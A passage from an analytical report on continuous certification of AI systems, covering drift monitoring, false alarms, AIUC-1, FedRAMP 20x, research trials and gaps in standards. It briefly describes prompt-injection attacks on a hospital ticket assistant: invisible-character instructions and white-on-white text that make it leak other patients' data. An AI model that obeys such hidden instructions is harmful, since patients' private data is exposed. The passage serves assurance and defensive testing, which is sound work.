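| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |

ETSI gives a common rule of thumb: an index below 0.1 means stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and anything higher means major drift. The company's limit is 0.20, so the shift in the table would fail. ETSI's example report covers the first week of August 2025, when the index is 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days running. The status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". The repair plan is to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales its inputs, by 15 August, eight days after the report.

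The example shows how a certificate can respond to drift within days, but a scheme would need to address weaknesses in the index. One is that the result depends on the bins. If the analyst merged the two cheaper bins into one and the two more expensive bins into another, the split of the same sales would move from 50/50 to 70/30, and the index would be 0.17, which passes. The provider should therefore fix the bins before the first test.

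The index also measures the inputs, not the forecasts. It might rise because a shop sells more cheap goods, even though the forecasts stay accurate. It might also stay near zero while the forecasts fail, if customers stop responding to discounts but the mix of prices stays the same. The company can check the forecasts directly a week later, when it knows the actual sales, so the index is useful as an early warning during that week.

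When the company retrains the model on recent data, the index uses that data as its new baseline and falls close to zero whether or not the forecasts have improved. To confirm that retraining worked, an assessor should check the retrained model's forecasts against sales that weren't in its training data. Retraining also produces a new model, which ETSI's rules require the company to assess at deployment.

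### False alarms

Frequent tests find problems sooner, but they also raise more false alarms. A weekly test like the leak test, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system each time, raises at least one false alarm in about 93% of years. Twenty independent tests of this kind would raise at least one in 64% of weeks. Staff who investigate that many will soon stop taking them seriously, and the hospital may start to ignore the certificate's status.

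Requiring several failures in a row helps here too, as the retail company's three days suggest. If a daily test has the same 5% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, three consecutive false failures occur in only about 4% of years. The price is slower detection:

| Chance that the daily test catches a real fault | Average wait for one failure | Average wait for three failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
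| 100% | 1 day | 3 days |
| 80% | 1.25 days | 4.8 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 14 days |

So the rule works well for large faults and badly for subtle ones, which might go on leaking data for two weeks.

Consecutive days often aren't independent, either. A weekend sale can distort the data for three days even if the model is fine. If each daily figure covers the previous seven days, consecutive figures share six days of data, so the second and third failures add little evidence to the first. ETSI's published specification for the retail example sets the 0.20 limit but doesn't state a three-day rule. A scheme should state one in advance. Otherwise, the provider could wait for a fourth or fifth day whenever a failure was inconvenient.

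ACME can generate new evidence for the ticket assistant at any time, so when a weekly test fails, it can immediately run a second test on fresh tickets. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a sound assistant fails both tests at least once in about 12% of years. Waiting for two failed weeks in a row gives the same rate but allows an extra week of possible leaks. ACME has to set the retest rule beforehand and record both results. A larger sample can also reduce false alarms and missed faults at the same time.

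The rule should also depend on the harm an error could cause. Waiting three days is sensible for a sales forecast, but a single confirmed case of one patient receiving another's diagnosis is already an incident, and there is no reason to wait for two more.

### New attacks on an unchanged system

Suppose a researcher discovers in May that instructions written in invisible characters can make the assistant reveal earlier tickets. The model, prompts and filter haven't changed since April, when the assistant passed its security tests. Those tests contained no invisible characters, so they provide no evidence about this attack.

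A system that watches only for changes to the assistant wouldn't react to new attacks, because all the configuration pins in Srivastava's register would still match. The register has a field for other events that invalidate the evidence, which is required for the most serious claims, but someone has to think to list new attacks there. Srivastava also notes that attackers respond to a system's defences, so a result about misuse holds only for the version and the amount of effort tested. A security certificate should therefore name the edition of the attack collection the assessors used, just as it names the version of the model. When a new edition appears, the old result stays on record as a result about the old attacks.

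Under the AI Act, a new attack isn't a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. But under Article 44, a notified body must act when it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, whatever the cause. A high-risk system can therefore lose its certificate because of an attack that didn't exist when the body issued it.

After such a discovery, ACME should test the attack on the certified version and decide whether to switch off the affected function in the meantime. According to Srivastava's figures, if 29 attempts all fail, ACME can be 95% confident that the attack works less than 10% of the time. To be equally confident that it works less than 1% of the time, ACME needs 299 attempts without a success, and for less than 0.1% it needs 2,995. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. An attacker will keep adjusting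 the wording until something works, so ACME should also have people try to get round the defence.

The register should mark the security claims "under review" during this work and leave unrelated results, such as the accuracy of summaries, in force. It shouldn't describe the attack in detail until ACME has a fix, because the details would help other attackers. The hospital still needs to know which function to avoid, and ACME can tell it privately.

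### Suspending and restoring a certificate

Under ETSI's method, if a result falls outside the limits, the conformity status "shall be either revoked or adjusted". The scheme has to decide which response fits which failure, and Srivastava offers some defaults. If serious harm occurs, the system stops until somebody has reviewed it. If a safeguard fails its retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and the system stops if that safeguard was the only barrier. Repeated near misses lead to a repair and an independent retest.

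Missing the repair deadline should have consequences too. ETSI's retail example ends with the repair plan, so it doesn't show what happens if the company misses its 15 August deadline. Without a rule, a system could stay "non-conformant (temporary)" indefinitely. A scheme might suspend the certificate on 16 August, then withdraw it 60 days later unless the provider has shown that the repair worked. The certifier could allow more time for a difficult repair, but it should publish the new date.

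To restore a suspended certificate, the provider should have to explain what caused the failure and pass the failed test on fresh data, since a pass without an explanation may be luck. The certifier should also test whatever else the repair could have affected. For example, a stricter output filter might stop the leaks by deleting the appointment times from replies to patients.

If the certificate is suspended on a Friday evening, the hospital's staff need to know whether to check every draft, switch off one function or stop using the assistant. ACME and the hospital should agree on this when they sign the contract, because a hospital with no fallback will probably carry on using the assistant.

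## What the schemes now running have shown

ACME can already have outsiders test its assistant repeatedly, without waiting for a CABCA certificate. AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for AI agents, combines a yearly audit with tests every three months. The US government's FedRAMP programme, which covers cloud services, is replacing long written descriptions of security with automated checks. European research projects have also tried parts of continuous certification on a small scale.

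### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. An application takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

ACME would first choose which agent to certify. Schellman suggests starting with the one that has the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if it fails. But the security executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the provider decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows belong to it. ACME could therefore submit the version that only drafts replies and leave out the one that pays refunds.

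AIUC's staff would then compare ACME's policies, safeguards and test procedures with the standard, and help ACME fill the gaps. For example, ACME might have no plan for what to do if the assistant invents a refund policy and customers lose money. Once the gaps were filled, AIUC would attack the assistant with adversarial scenarios, looking for invented answers, leaked data, harmful replies and unsafe use of tools. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company whose agents hold the certificate, says there are thousands of these scenarios, derived from real incidents.

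Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence for each applicable requirement. AIUC then reviews the file and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter, and the whole assessment takes place again after a year.

This would have helped the hospital with the March model. AIUC-1 calls for providers to get formal approval for a change of model and to test it internally before release. AIUC would then have run its own tests on the new model by April. However, Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the hospital would have had to ask ACME for the April results. Even with quarterly tests, one material change a month would leave the running version untested about 68% of the time, as calculated earlier.

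### What the 51 requirements cover

AIUC published the full text of its 15 July 2026 release with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The release has 51 live requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Of which outside tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Prevent personal data from leaking through outputs and logs |
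| Security | 10 | 1 | Stop agents from acting beyond their authority |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope replies |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Name a person to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

Only six requirements consist of outside tests. For the other 45, the auditor looks at policies, settings, logs and records. Both requirements on society let the provider "implement or document" its guardrails, and Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. Several requirements are optional, including those for flagging risky outputs to a person and for letting users stop the agent.

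None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. The requirement on personal data calls for safeguards such as filters, and Schellman lists data leakage among the risks that AIUC tests, but the requirement sets no limit like ACME's 0.5%. Two certificate holders could therefore have very different leak rates. A buyer would need to ask what pass mark AIUC applied and how far below it the agent's leak rate was.

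Under the standard, a provider should define which changes need approval. AIUC's example is any change that moves test performance by 10% or more in either direction. Without the fixed baseline described earlier, ten successive updates that each increased leaks by 9% would pass without approval and leave the leak rate 2.4 times as high.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, it merged a requirement to document change approvals into the one on accountability. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks much faster than a standards committee could, but certificates issued in different quarters may be based on different requirements. Each certificate therefore needs to state which release of the standard it used, as a test record states the version of the tool. AIUC recommends that assurance records include this information.

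### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. ISO, by contrast, writes standards but does not certify anyone, and a separate accreditation body checks the certifiers.

The auditors provide a second check. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February (Schellman, 2026), and BSI also offers the service (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC checks new auditors by watching them work. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, held provisional accreditation during such a "witness audit" and announced full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). But the provider picks its own auditor from the list, and the auditor doesn't run the adversarial tests. If AIUC's test set contained no tickets in Polish, even an auditor who checked every document perfectly would not find out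 how the assistant handles them.

AIUC also helps applicants fix the gaps that it later tests. Its advice is probably good, since few people know the tests better. But it may coach applicants towards its own tests, and may find it awkward to fail an agent whose safeguards it helped design. The ISO independence rules described earlier bar recent advisers from certifying management systems for this reason.

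Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and many ratings turned out to be inflated. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent's actions lead to a claim.

Their reply is somewhat persuasive, but its strength depends on the sums involved. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, and the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, so approving the agent is still profitable. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100,000 and AIUC should refuse. The incentive to refuse is weaker if the holder buys no insurance or if another insurer bears most of the loss, and it doesn't cover harm that never leads to a claim, such as a leak the patient never discovers.

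AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance, warns in its submission that relying on a few assurance companies or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". It also tells financial institutions that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that the institution has configured an agent properly in its own systems. The same applies to the hospital, because it connected the assistant to an appointment system that AIUC would not have tested.

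### The holders and their results

There are at least seven certificate holders. The accounting firm KPMG, itself a holder, names four earlier ones: Fin, a customer service agent; Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers; and the programming tools Cursor and Lovable. The others include Fieldguide and the finance software company BlackLine, which joined on 18 November 2026, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

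An "AIUC-1 certified" badge looks the same on all of these agents, though some do much riskier work than others. KPMG's aIQ Capture interviews the firm's own staff and turns their knowledge into notes that colleagues can use, according to CFO Dive. A customer service agent deals with strangers, who may try to trick it.

Certificate holders tend to describe their testing by the number of tests. KPMG, for example, reports more than 900 technical tests of its agent, but the number of failures matters at least as much. If all 900 tests had been random samples of one kind of task and none had failed, the true failure rate would be below about 0.33% with 95% confidence. With five failures, the bound would be about 1.2%. Adversarial tests aren't random samples of normal use, so these bounds would apply only to the attacks AIUC tried. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is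 "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risk.

Holders can add the certificate to their entry in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that piloted continuous certification for cloud services. Customers can check there whether a company holds the certificate. To judge the agent, they would also need to know the certificate's scope, the release of the standard, the date of the last retest and the unresolved findings.

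### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, announced a joint assurance certification that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

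SOC 2 would cover ACME's internal controls, and AIUC-1 would cover how the assistant behaves under attack. Both need much of the same evidence, including access controls, logs and change approvals, so one audit visit could replace two.

The pairing also brings in accountants, whose licences and peer reviews don't depend on AIUC. This could partly address the criticism that AIUC oversees its own auditors. However, peer reviewers who can judge whether an accountant sampled enough records may know little about the quality of a set of adversarial prompts.

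The new certificate may also inherit the weaknesses of the SOC 2 market, leaving buyers with two template reports instead of one. The AICPA, which has warned its members about such reports, now has its name on a product that will compete in the same market. It is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and taking comments until mid-January, so companies in the pilot may have to adapt to new criteria soon after the launch.

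### FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services so that US federal agencies don't each have to repeat the whole review. For years it was a bottleneck. By July 2024, it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others were waiting (FedRAMP, 2025).

The new track, 20x, is built on Key Security Indicators. Each describes a security outcome, such as strong sign-in protection on every account. Under the older process, a provider described its sign-in controls in a long document. In 20x, the provider's software queries the sign-in system and produces a result that an agency's software can read. If one of 400 accounts loses its protection, the next check should find it. The rules for the second pilot required automated checks at least every seven days for services at the "low" impact level and at least every three days at "moderate".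 Evidence that software can't collect, such as whether staff have had training, had to be checked at least every three months.

| Period | Submissions and authorisations |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025, whole programme | 144 authorisations; backlog cleared |
| First 20x pilot, from May 2025 | 26 submissions; 12 initial authorisations at the low level |
| Second 20x pilot, November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions; first authorisations on 6 March |

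The first two rows come from FedRAMP's account of its progress, and the third from FedRAMP (2026). GSA, which runs the programme, reported in August 2025 that the average time to authorise a service had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025).

Most of this improvement must have a cause other than the automated checks. GSA gave the five-week figure when only four services had been authorised through 20x, while the programme as a whole had authorised 114 that fiscal year. Even if the year's final total of 144 includes all 12 of the initial pilot authorisations, 132 services took the older route. FedTech (2026) credits streamlined reviews as well as automation. The first services in the second pilot were authorised about 15 weeks after it opened, though providers must have spent part of that time preparing submissions.

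The pilots give better evidence on feasibility. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes from the first authorisations that providers could deliver automated validation. It also reports that, because of unexpected demand, staff finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 submissions during the first phase, and that a government shutdown then stopped them from meeting providers for six weeks. Automation made the evidence quicker to produce, but people still had to decide whether the checks measured the right things. An AI scheme is likely to face the same problem, since its metrics will be harder to judge.

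Secureframe, which sells compliance software, reports that the 20x track has since moved beyond the pilot stage and that FedRAMP has issued the first certificates in its new classes. Secureframe also describes the older process as too expensive for most cloud providers. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's description and does not measure what 20x saves.

FedRAMP's 2025 rules on change notification also set different requirements for different types of change. Providers don't have to report routine maintenance. They must report an "adaptive" change, a moderate one, within ten business days of finishing it. For a "transformative" change, they must give notice of their initial plans at least 30 business days before they start, then send the final plans, and report again afterwards. If ACME's change of model had counted as transformative, its customers would have had six weeks' notice, long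 enough to run their own tests.

FedRAMP gives priority to some AI services, and these were among the few kinds of service that could apply for the second pilot. But the indicators cover the security of the cloud service, including access, encryption, logging and recovery from failures. An assistant could meet every one and still put a patient's diagnosis in a reply to somebody else. So 20x is useful to AI certification mainly as a model for handling evidence, and behaviour has to be tested separately.

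### Three European trials

MEDINA, a European research project that ran from 2020 to 2023, built tools for the continuous certification of cloud services. It worked from a draft EU certification scheme whose highest level called for automated monitoring of some requirements. The tools helped people choose a metric for each requirement, collected evidence from cloud systems and compared it with target values. They also stored hashes of the evidence on a blockchain, so that a provider couldn't change the evidence without being detected.

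Two industrial partners, Bosch and the software company Fabasoft, tried out the tools. Software could check whether a database was encrypted. For organisational requirements, such as having a suitable policy and following it, the software could search documents for relevant passages, but an auditor still had to judge them. MEDINA also designed a way to combine many small results into a proposed certificate status, so that one badly configured test server wouldn't count as much as an exposed customer database. But the EU had not adopted the underlying scheme when the project ended, so MEDINA never had to withdraw a real certificate from a company that objected.

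The Swiss scheme by Forster, Schilling and colleagues applies similar ideas to AI. They implemented it with machine-learning pipelines, which build and test a model in fixed steps, and Jira, a program for tracking requirements and tasks. A pipeline can repeat a robustness test each time developers retrain the model. Jira can link the result to the requirement it supports and show which requirements still lack evidence. Many companies already use both kinds of tool, so ACME could adopt the approach without buying a separate compliance system. The approach works best for reliability and worst for human oversight, which lacks established metrics. How far a Jira ticket marked "done" can be trusted also depends on the person who closed it.

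In 2025, a proof of concept applied CABCA to a system that answers questions about medical images. Such a system is harder to check than a server's settings. Software can score a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, against a doctor's label. A free-text answer can be right in one sentence and dangerously wrong in the next, so an expert or a carefully checked model has to judge it. Doctors also have to decide which errors matter most, since missing a tumour is worse than mistaking the left lung for the right in a description that nobody acts on. A trial on one system can show that the CABCA cycle is workable, but the people running a scheme would also need to know whether two teams starting from the same law would choose similar metrics and reach the same verdict.

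The five cases differ most in who makes the decision and what happens after a failure.

| | AIUC-1 | FedRAMP 20x | MEDINA | Swiss scheme | CABCA trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI agent, as the provider defines it | A cloud service | A cloud service | An AI system | A medical image question-answering system |
| Tests | Adversarial tests and an audit of controls | Automated checks of security indicators, plus review | Automated checks of cloud systems, plus documents | Metrics where they exist, expert judgement elsewhere | Metrics derived from legal and other requirements |
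| Frequency | Tests quarterly, audit yearly | Every three or seven days for automated checks in the second pilot | Continuous | When the pipeline runs | On a schedule and after changes, under the method |
| Decision-maker | AIUC | FedRAMP; each agency then approves its own use | A certification body, by design | The certifier | The provider, an assessor or a certification body, under the method |
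| Public status | Optional entry in an industry registry | Government marketplace | Research project | Research project | Research project |
| Consequence of failure | The provider tracks repairs; buyers must ask about retests | Corrective action; possible loss of authorisation | Suspension or withdrawal, by design | No certificate until the provider meets the requirements | Status revoked or adjusted, under the method |

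Only AIUC-1 and FedRAMP have operated with paying customers and under commercial pressure. AIUC-1 tests how AI behaves but publishes little about the results. FedRAMP has a public register and frequent checks, but it doesn't test behaviour. ACME's hospital would want behaviour tests as well as a public register and frequent checks.

### Whether certified AI systems fail less often

No published study shows that certified AI systems fail less often than uncertified ones. AIUC-1 is barely a year old and few organisations hold it, and FedRAMP's figures cover authorisations, not security breaches. The European trials examined whether the process works but did not measure whether it reduces harm to users.

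Evidence from certificates in other fields is somewhat encouraging. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. But organisations choose whether to apply, and those that do may already be more careful.

If careful providers are more likely to get certified, certified systems can fail much less often than others even if the certificate has no effect. Suppose there are 100 careful providers, whose systems each have a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, and 100 careless ones, whose systems have a 10% chance. If 80 of the careful providers and 20 of the careless ones get certified, 3.6% of the certified systems would have a serious failure each year, against 8.4% of the others. AIUC-1 may well attract careful companies. Fieldguide, for example, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate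 and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The hospital can choose a certified assistant and face less risk whatever the reason for the gap. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know the reason, because any advantage that came from who applied will disappear once careless providers have to get certified too.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel separated the two effects for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management standard, using records from large certification companies. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than others, and their number of cases fell by about a fifth after certification. So a certificate can both attract safer organisations and make them safer. The finding may not carry over fully to AI, because bad replies from an AI assistant are harder to count than workplace injuries, and software changes faster than factories do.

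### A study that could settle the question

A scheme with more applicants than it can handle could choose by lottery which ones to certify first. FedRAMP's first pilot had too many applicants, with 26 submissions and time to review only half. Providers that won the lottery would go through certification at once, and the rest would wait a year. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be about equally careful at the start. Researchers comparing the groups should keep every provider in its original group, even if it drops out or fails, because otherwise they would be comparing successful applicants with everybody else.

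An outside laboratory would then measure failures the same way for both groups. It can't rely on the providers' own incident reports, because AIUC-1 requires certified providers to log what their agents do. A certified provider may therefore discover leaks that an uncertified one never notices, and seem to have the worse system. The laboratory could secretly send test tickets through ordinary customer accounts, before the lottery and every month afterwards. It should write its own tickets, because certified providers will have practised on the certifier's.

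The required size of the study depends on which outcome it measures. If 10% of uncertified systems have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, the study would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No AI scheme is known to have that many applicants.

Comparing leak rates takes far fewer systems, because every system provides a measurement, not just the few that have a serious incident. Suppose leak rates vary widely, with about two-thirds of systems between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical rate. The study could then detect a halving of the typical rate with about 33 systems in each group, provided the laboratory sends each system enough tickets to measure its rate accurately. A growing scheme could realistically attract the 66 applicants this requires.

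The laboratory should also record how many tickets each assistant handles well, since a provider can reduce leaks by making its assistant refuse more requests. It should follow the systems through at least one change of model, because certification might improve a system in the month of the audit but make no difference six months later, when the hospital would still be relying on the certificate.

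## Which standards exist and which are missing

ACME now offers the assistant to a second hospital, in another country, and shows it the same certificate. For the certificate to mean the same thing to both hospitals, their assessors must agree on what the assistant must do, and on how to test it and what counts as a pass. They must also agree on which tools are good enough, how to record the evidence, which changes require new tests, where to look up the certificate's status and who is competent to judge. Published standards cover some of these seven matters well and others hardly at all.

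### Requirements

For high-risk systems in the EU, the AI Act's harmonised standards will matter most. Regulators presume that a provider who follows such a standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This "presumption of conformity" starts only when the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

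The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. So far the Commission has cited one standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as covering the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

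The standards closest to ACME's certificate are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May. The drafts on cybersecurity and logging, which iTeh Standards lists as *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026), date from July.

The delay has already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists late standards as one reason compliance was a heavier burden than expected. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the other standards by about the start of September 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the December date, and even then providers would have no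 time to apply them.

EN 18286 supports only the Act's article on quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate, robust or secure. ACME's model supplier has even less to follow, because the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models by October, according to the European Parliament's note. Suppliers can follow a code of practice instead, but it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, offers providers non-binding interim advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline*.

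ETSI already has a finished security standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Two of its provisions would have helped the hospital in March by requiring ACME to rerun evaluations on the supplier's new model and tell users about the change beforehand. However, the standard doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough. It also uses "should" for independent security testing, which is a recommendation under ETSI's drafting rules, so ACME could conform without any outside test. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU law that the standard supports.

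In the United States, NIST is writing "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of AI. NIST (2026) planned five volumes, including one for generative AI, which would cover the ticket assistant, and one for agents. NIST first aimed to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to April–June 2026. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October and still lists nothing newer than a January outline for predictive AI. (The name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The outline proposes penetration testing as one control, but SP 800-53 lets each organisation decide how often to do it and on which systems.

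The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, free to download since July 2025, is broader, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It is a good checklist for deciding what an audit should cover. But its control objectives state aims, such as validating inputs, without setting acceptable failure rates.

### Test methods and thresholds

The most relevant published document on testing is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from November 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as requirements and guidance for applying an existing series of software testing standards to AI. Testers identify the risks of a system and its development, then choose test practices and techniques to suit those risks. Two assessors who follow it should both decide to test the assistant's replies for leaks, but one might send 200 tickets and the other 20,000.

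Part 3, on verification and validation, was still a draft in 2026, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026). SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) reported in January that Parts 7 and 8 were under development. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) gives its scope in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* as "technology-agnostic guidance" on planning and carrying out such attacks, so even the finished document is unlikely to contain a pass mark. Part 8 covers systems that answer written prompts with text, which makes it the closest to ACME's product.

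ETSI has solved a similar problem for consumer devices such as routers and smart speakers. It published baseline security requirements, then a companion specification for assessing products against them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying that the specification makes test results comparable. Tests under the specification can also help a manufacturer get Germany's IT Security Label.

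TS 104 216, a companion to EN 304 223, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It is harder to write than an equivalent for routers. A tester can check once whether every router ships with its own password, but an attack on an AI assistant may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth.

### Tools and evidence

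No standard sets a minimum quality for AI test tools. The closest document is TR 17894, a CEN and CENELEC technical report from December 2024. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a review of current methods, practices and tools for assessing the conformity of AI, so it does not set requirements.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has a method for rating software tools that could be adapted for AI. An engineer assesses whether an error in the tool could introduce or hide a fault, and how likely somebody is to notice the error. The engineer then assigns the tool one of three confidence levels, and the least favourable level requires the strongest evidence that the tool works. ACME's leak scorer would be at that level, because it can hide leaks and nobody checks most of its verdicts. A version for AI would also need figures, such as the minimum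 share of planted leaks that a scorer must find.

Evidence formats are further along. NIST has maintained OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, as a free set of formats since 2021. It has separate file types for a catalogue of controls, a description of the system, an assessment plan and the results. The files refer to one another, so software can trace a failed check back to the control it concerns. But OSCAL has no dedicated fields for what an AI test record needs, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the scorer's error rate. Users can add their own properties, but if one laboratory records a "leak-rate" per reply and another a "pii-rate" per log entry, a program that reads both files can't determine whether the numbers are comparable.

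### Changes, status and competence

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems. EN 304 223 requires companies to address the security risks of any new or updated setting. It also recommends that they treat "major" updates as new versions and retest them, but it doesn't define "major". ACME could therefore call the March model a minor update on the grounds that the product's name and screens stayed the same.

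ISO/IEC 17065 requires a product certifier to keep a record of what it has certified and to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid. This is enough for a buyer who checks once before signing a contract. A living certificate needs a status that software can read every day, but no standard defines such a status for AI. Two registers could both show "suspended", one because a test failed and the other because ACME paid its fee late.

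None of the accreditation standards described earlier specifies what skills a person needs to test an assistant for hidden instructions. EN 304 223 calls only for testers with "technical skills relevant to their AI systems".

| Matter | Best existing document | Publisher and status, December 2026 | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | EN 304 223, for security | ETSI; published December 2025 | Security duties of developers and operators | Accuracy, bias and other properties |
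| Test methods and thresholds | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO and IEC; published November 2025 | How to choose tests by risk | Test cases, sample sizes, pass marks |
| Qualification of tools | TR 17894 | CEN and CENELEC; published December 2024 | Which methods and tools exist | How accurate a tool must be |
| Evidence formats and interfaces | OSCAL | NIST; in use | Structure of controls, plans and results | Common fields for AI tests |
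| Material change | AI Act, definition of substantial modification | EU; guidelines in preparation in June | When a high-risk system counts as new | Routine changes of model or prompt |
| Status and registries | ISO/IEC 17065 | ISO and IEC; published 2012 | Certifiers confirm validity on request | A status that software can read, with reasons |
| Competence of assessors | ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC; published 2025 | Competence to audit AI management systems | Skills for testing a system's behaviour |

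Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Engineers could agree on field names and status codes within months, since nobody loses much if they choose "suspended" over "paused". Standards for test methods and tool qualification will take far longer, because somebody first has to find out which tests predict failures in real use. These standards also matter more, because the same assistant can pass in one country and fail in another if laboratories use different tests, whereas a buyer can sort out mismatched status codes with a phone call.

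### Why a management-system standard can't replace a test

EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so the provider writes its own test procedure, and the auditor checks that the procedure is suitable and that staff follow it. Providers will still be tempted to use the standard as evidence about their products, because it is the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far.

Suppose ACME's procedure requires 5,000 simulated attacks before each release, with fewer than 0.5% succeeding, while a competitor's requires only 50 and allows 10% to succeed. If both companies follow their procedures and keep the records, they could both pass their audits, and a hospital couldn't tell from the two certificates which assistant is safer. A good auditor might object to the 10%, but couldn't point to an agreed figure. Adding one to EN 18286 wouldn't help much, because the standard applies to every sector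 and a single limit can't suit a lift, a recruitment tool and a chatbot.

Management audits remain useful because a test standard can't make anyone investigate a failure or pay for the next round of tests. A test standard would also strengthen the audits, because the auditor could compare ACME's procedure with it and reject the procedure if it was too weak.

### What a standard for prompt injection would have to specify

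In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads. For example, a ticket could end with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to include another patient's last message in its reply. EN 304 223 names this risk in its introduction, but its provisions require systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks" in general and don't include a test for prompt injection. According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, ETSI has announced a follow-up report on generative AI, TR 104 159. However, ETSI's technical reports don't set requirements.

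Two laboratories could apply the same provision very differently. The first pastes 300 phrases from a public list into tickets, and the assistant resists them all. The second gives two experienced testers a week to adapt their attacks to the assistant's replies, and they obtain another patient's diagnosis. A usable standard would have to specify the points on which the laboratories differ. The entries for ACME below are illustrative.

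| What the standard must specify | Possible entry for ACME |
|---|---|
| Definition of the attack | Text in content that the assistant reads makes it do something that neither ACME nor the user asked for |
| System under test | The complete assistant, with its output filter and the hospital's permissions |
| Attacker | A member of the public who can send tickets and read the replies |
| Routes | Ticket text, attachments, old tickets and help-centre articles |
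| Harmful outcomes | Revealing another patient's data; giving a false appointment time |
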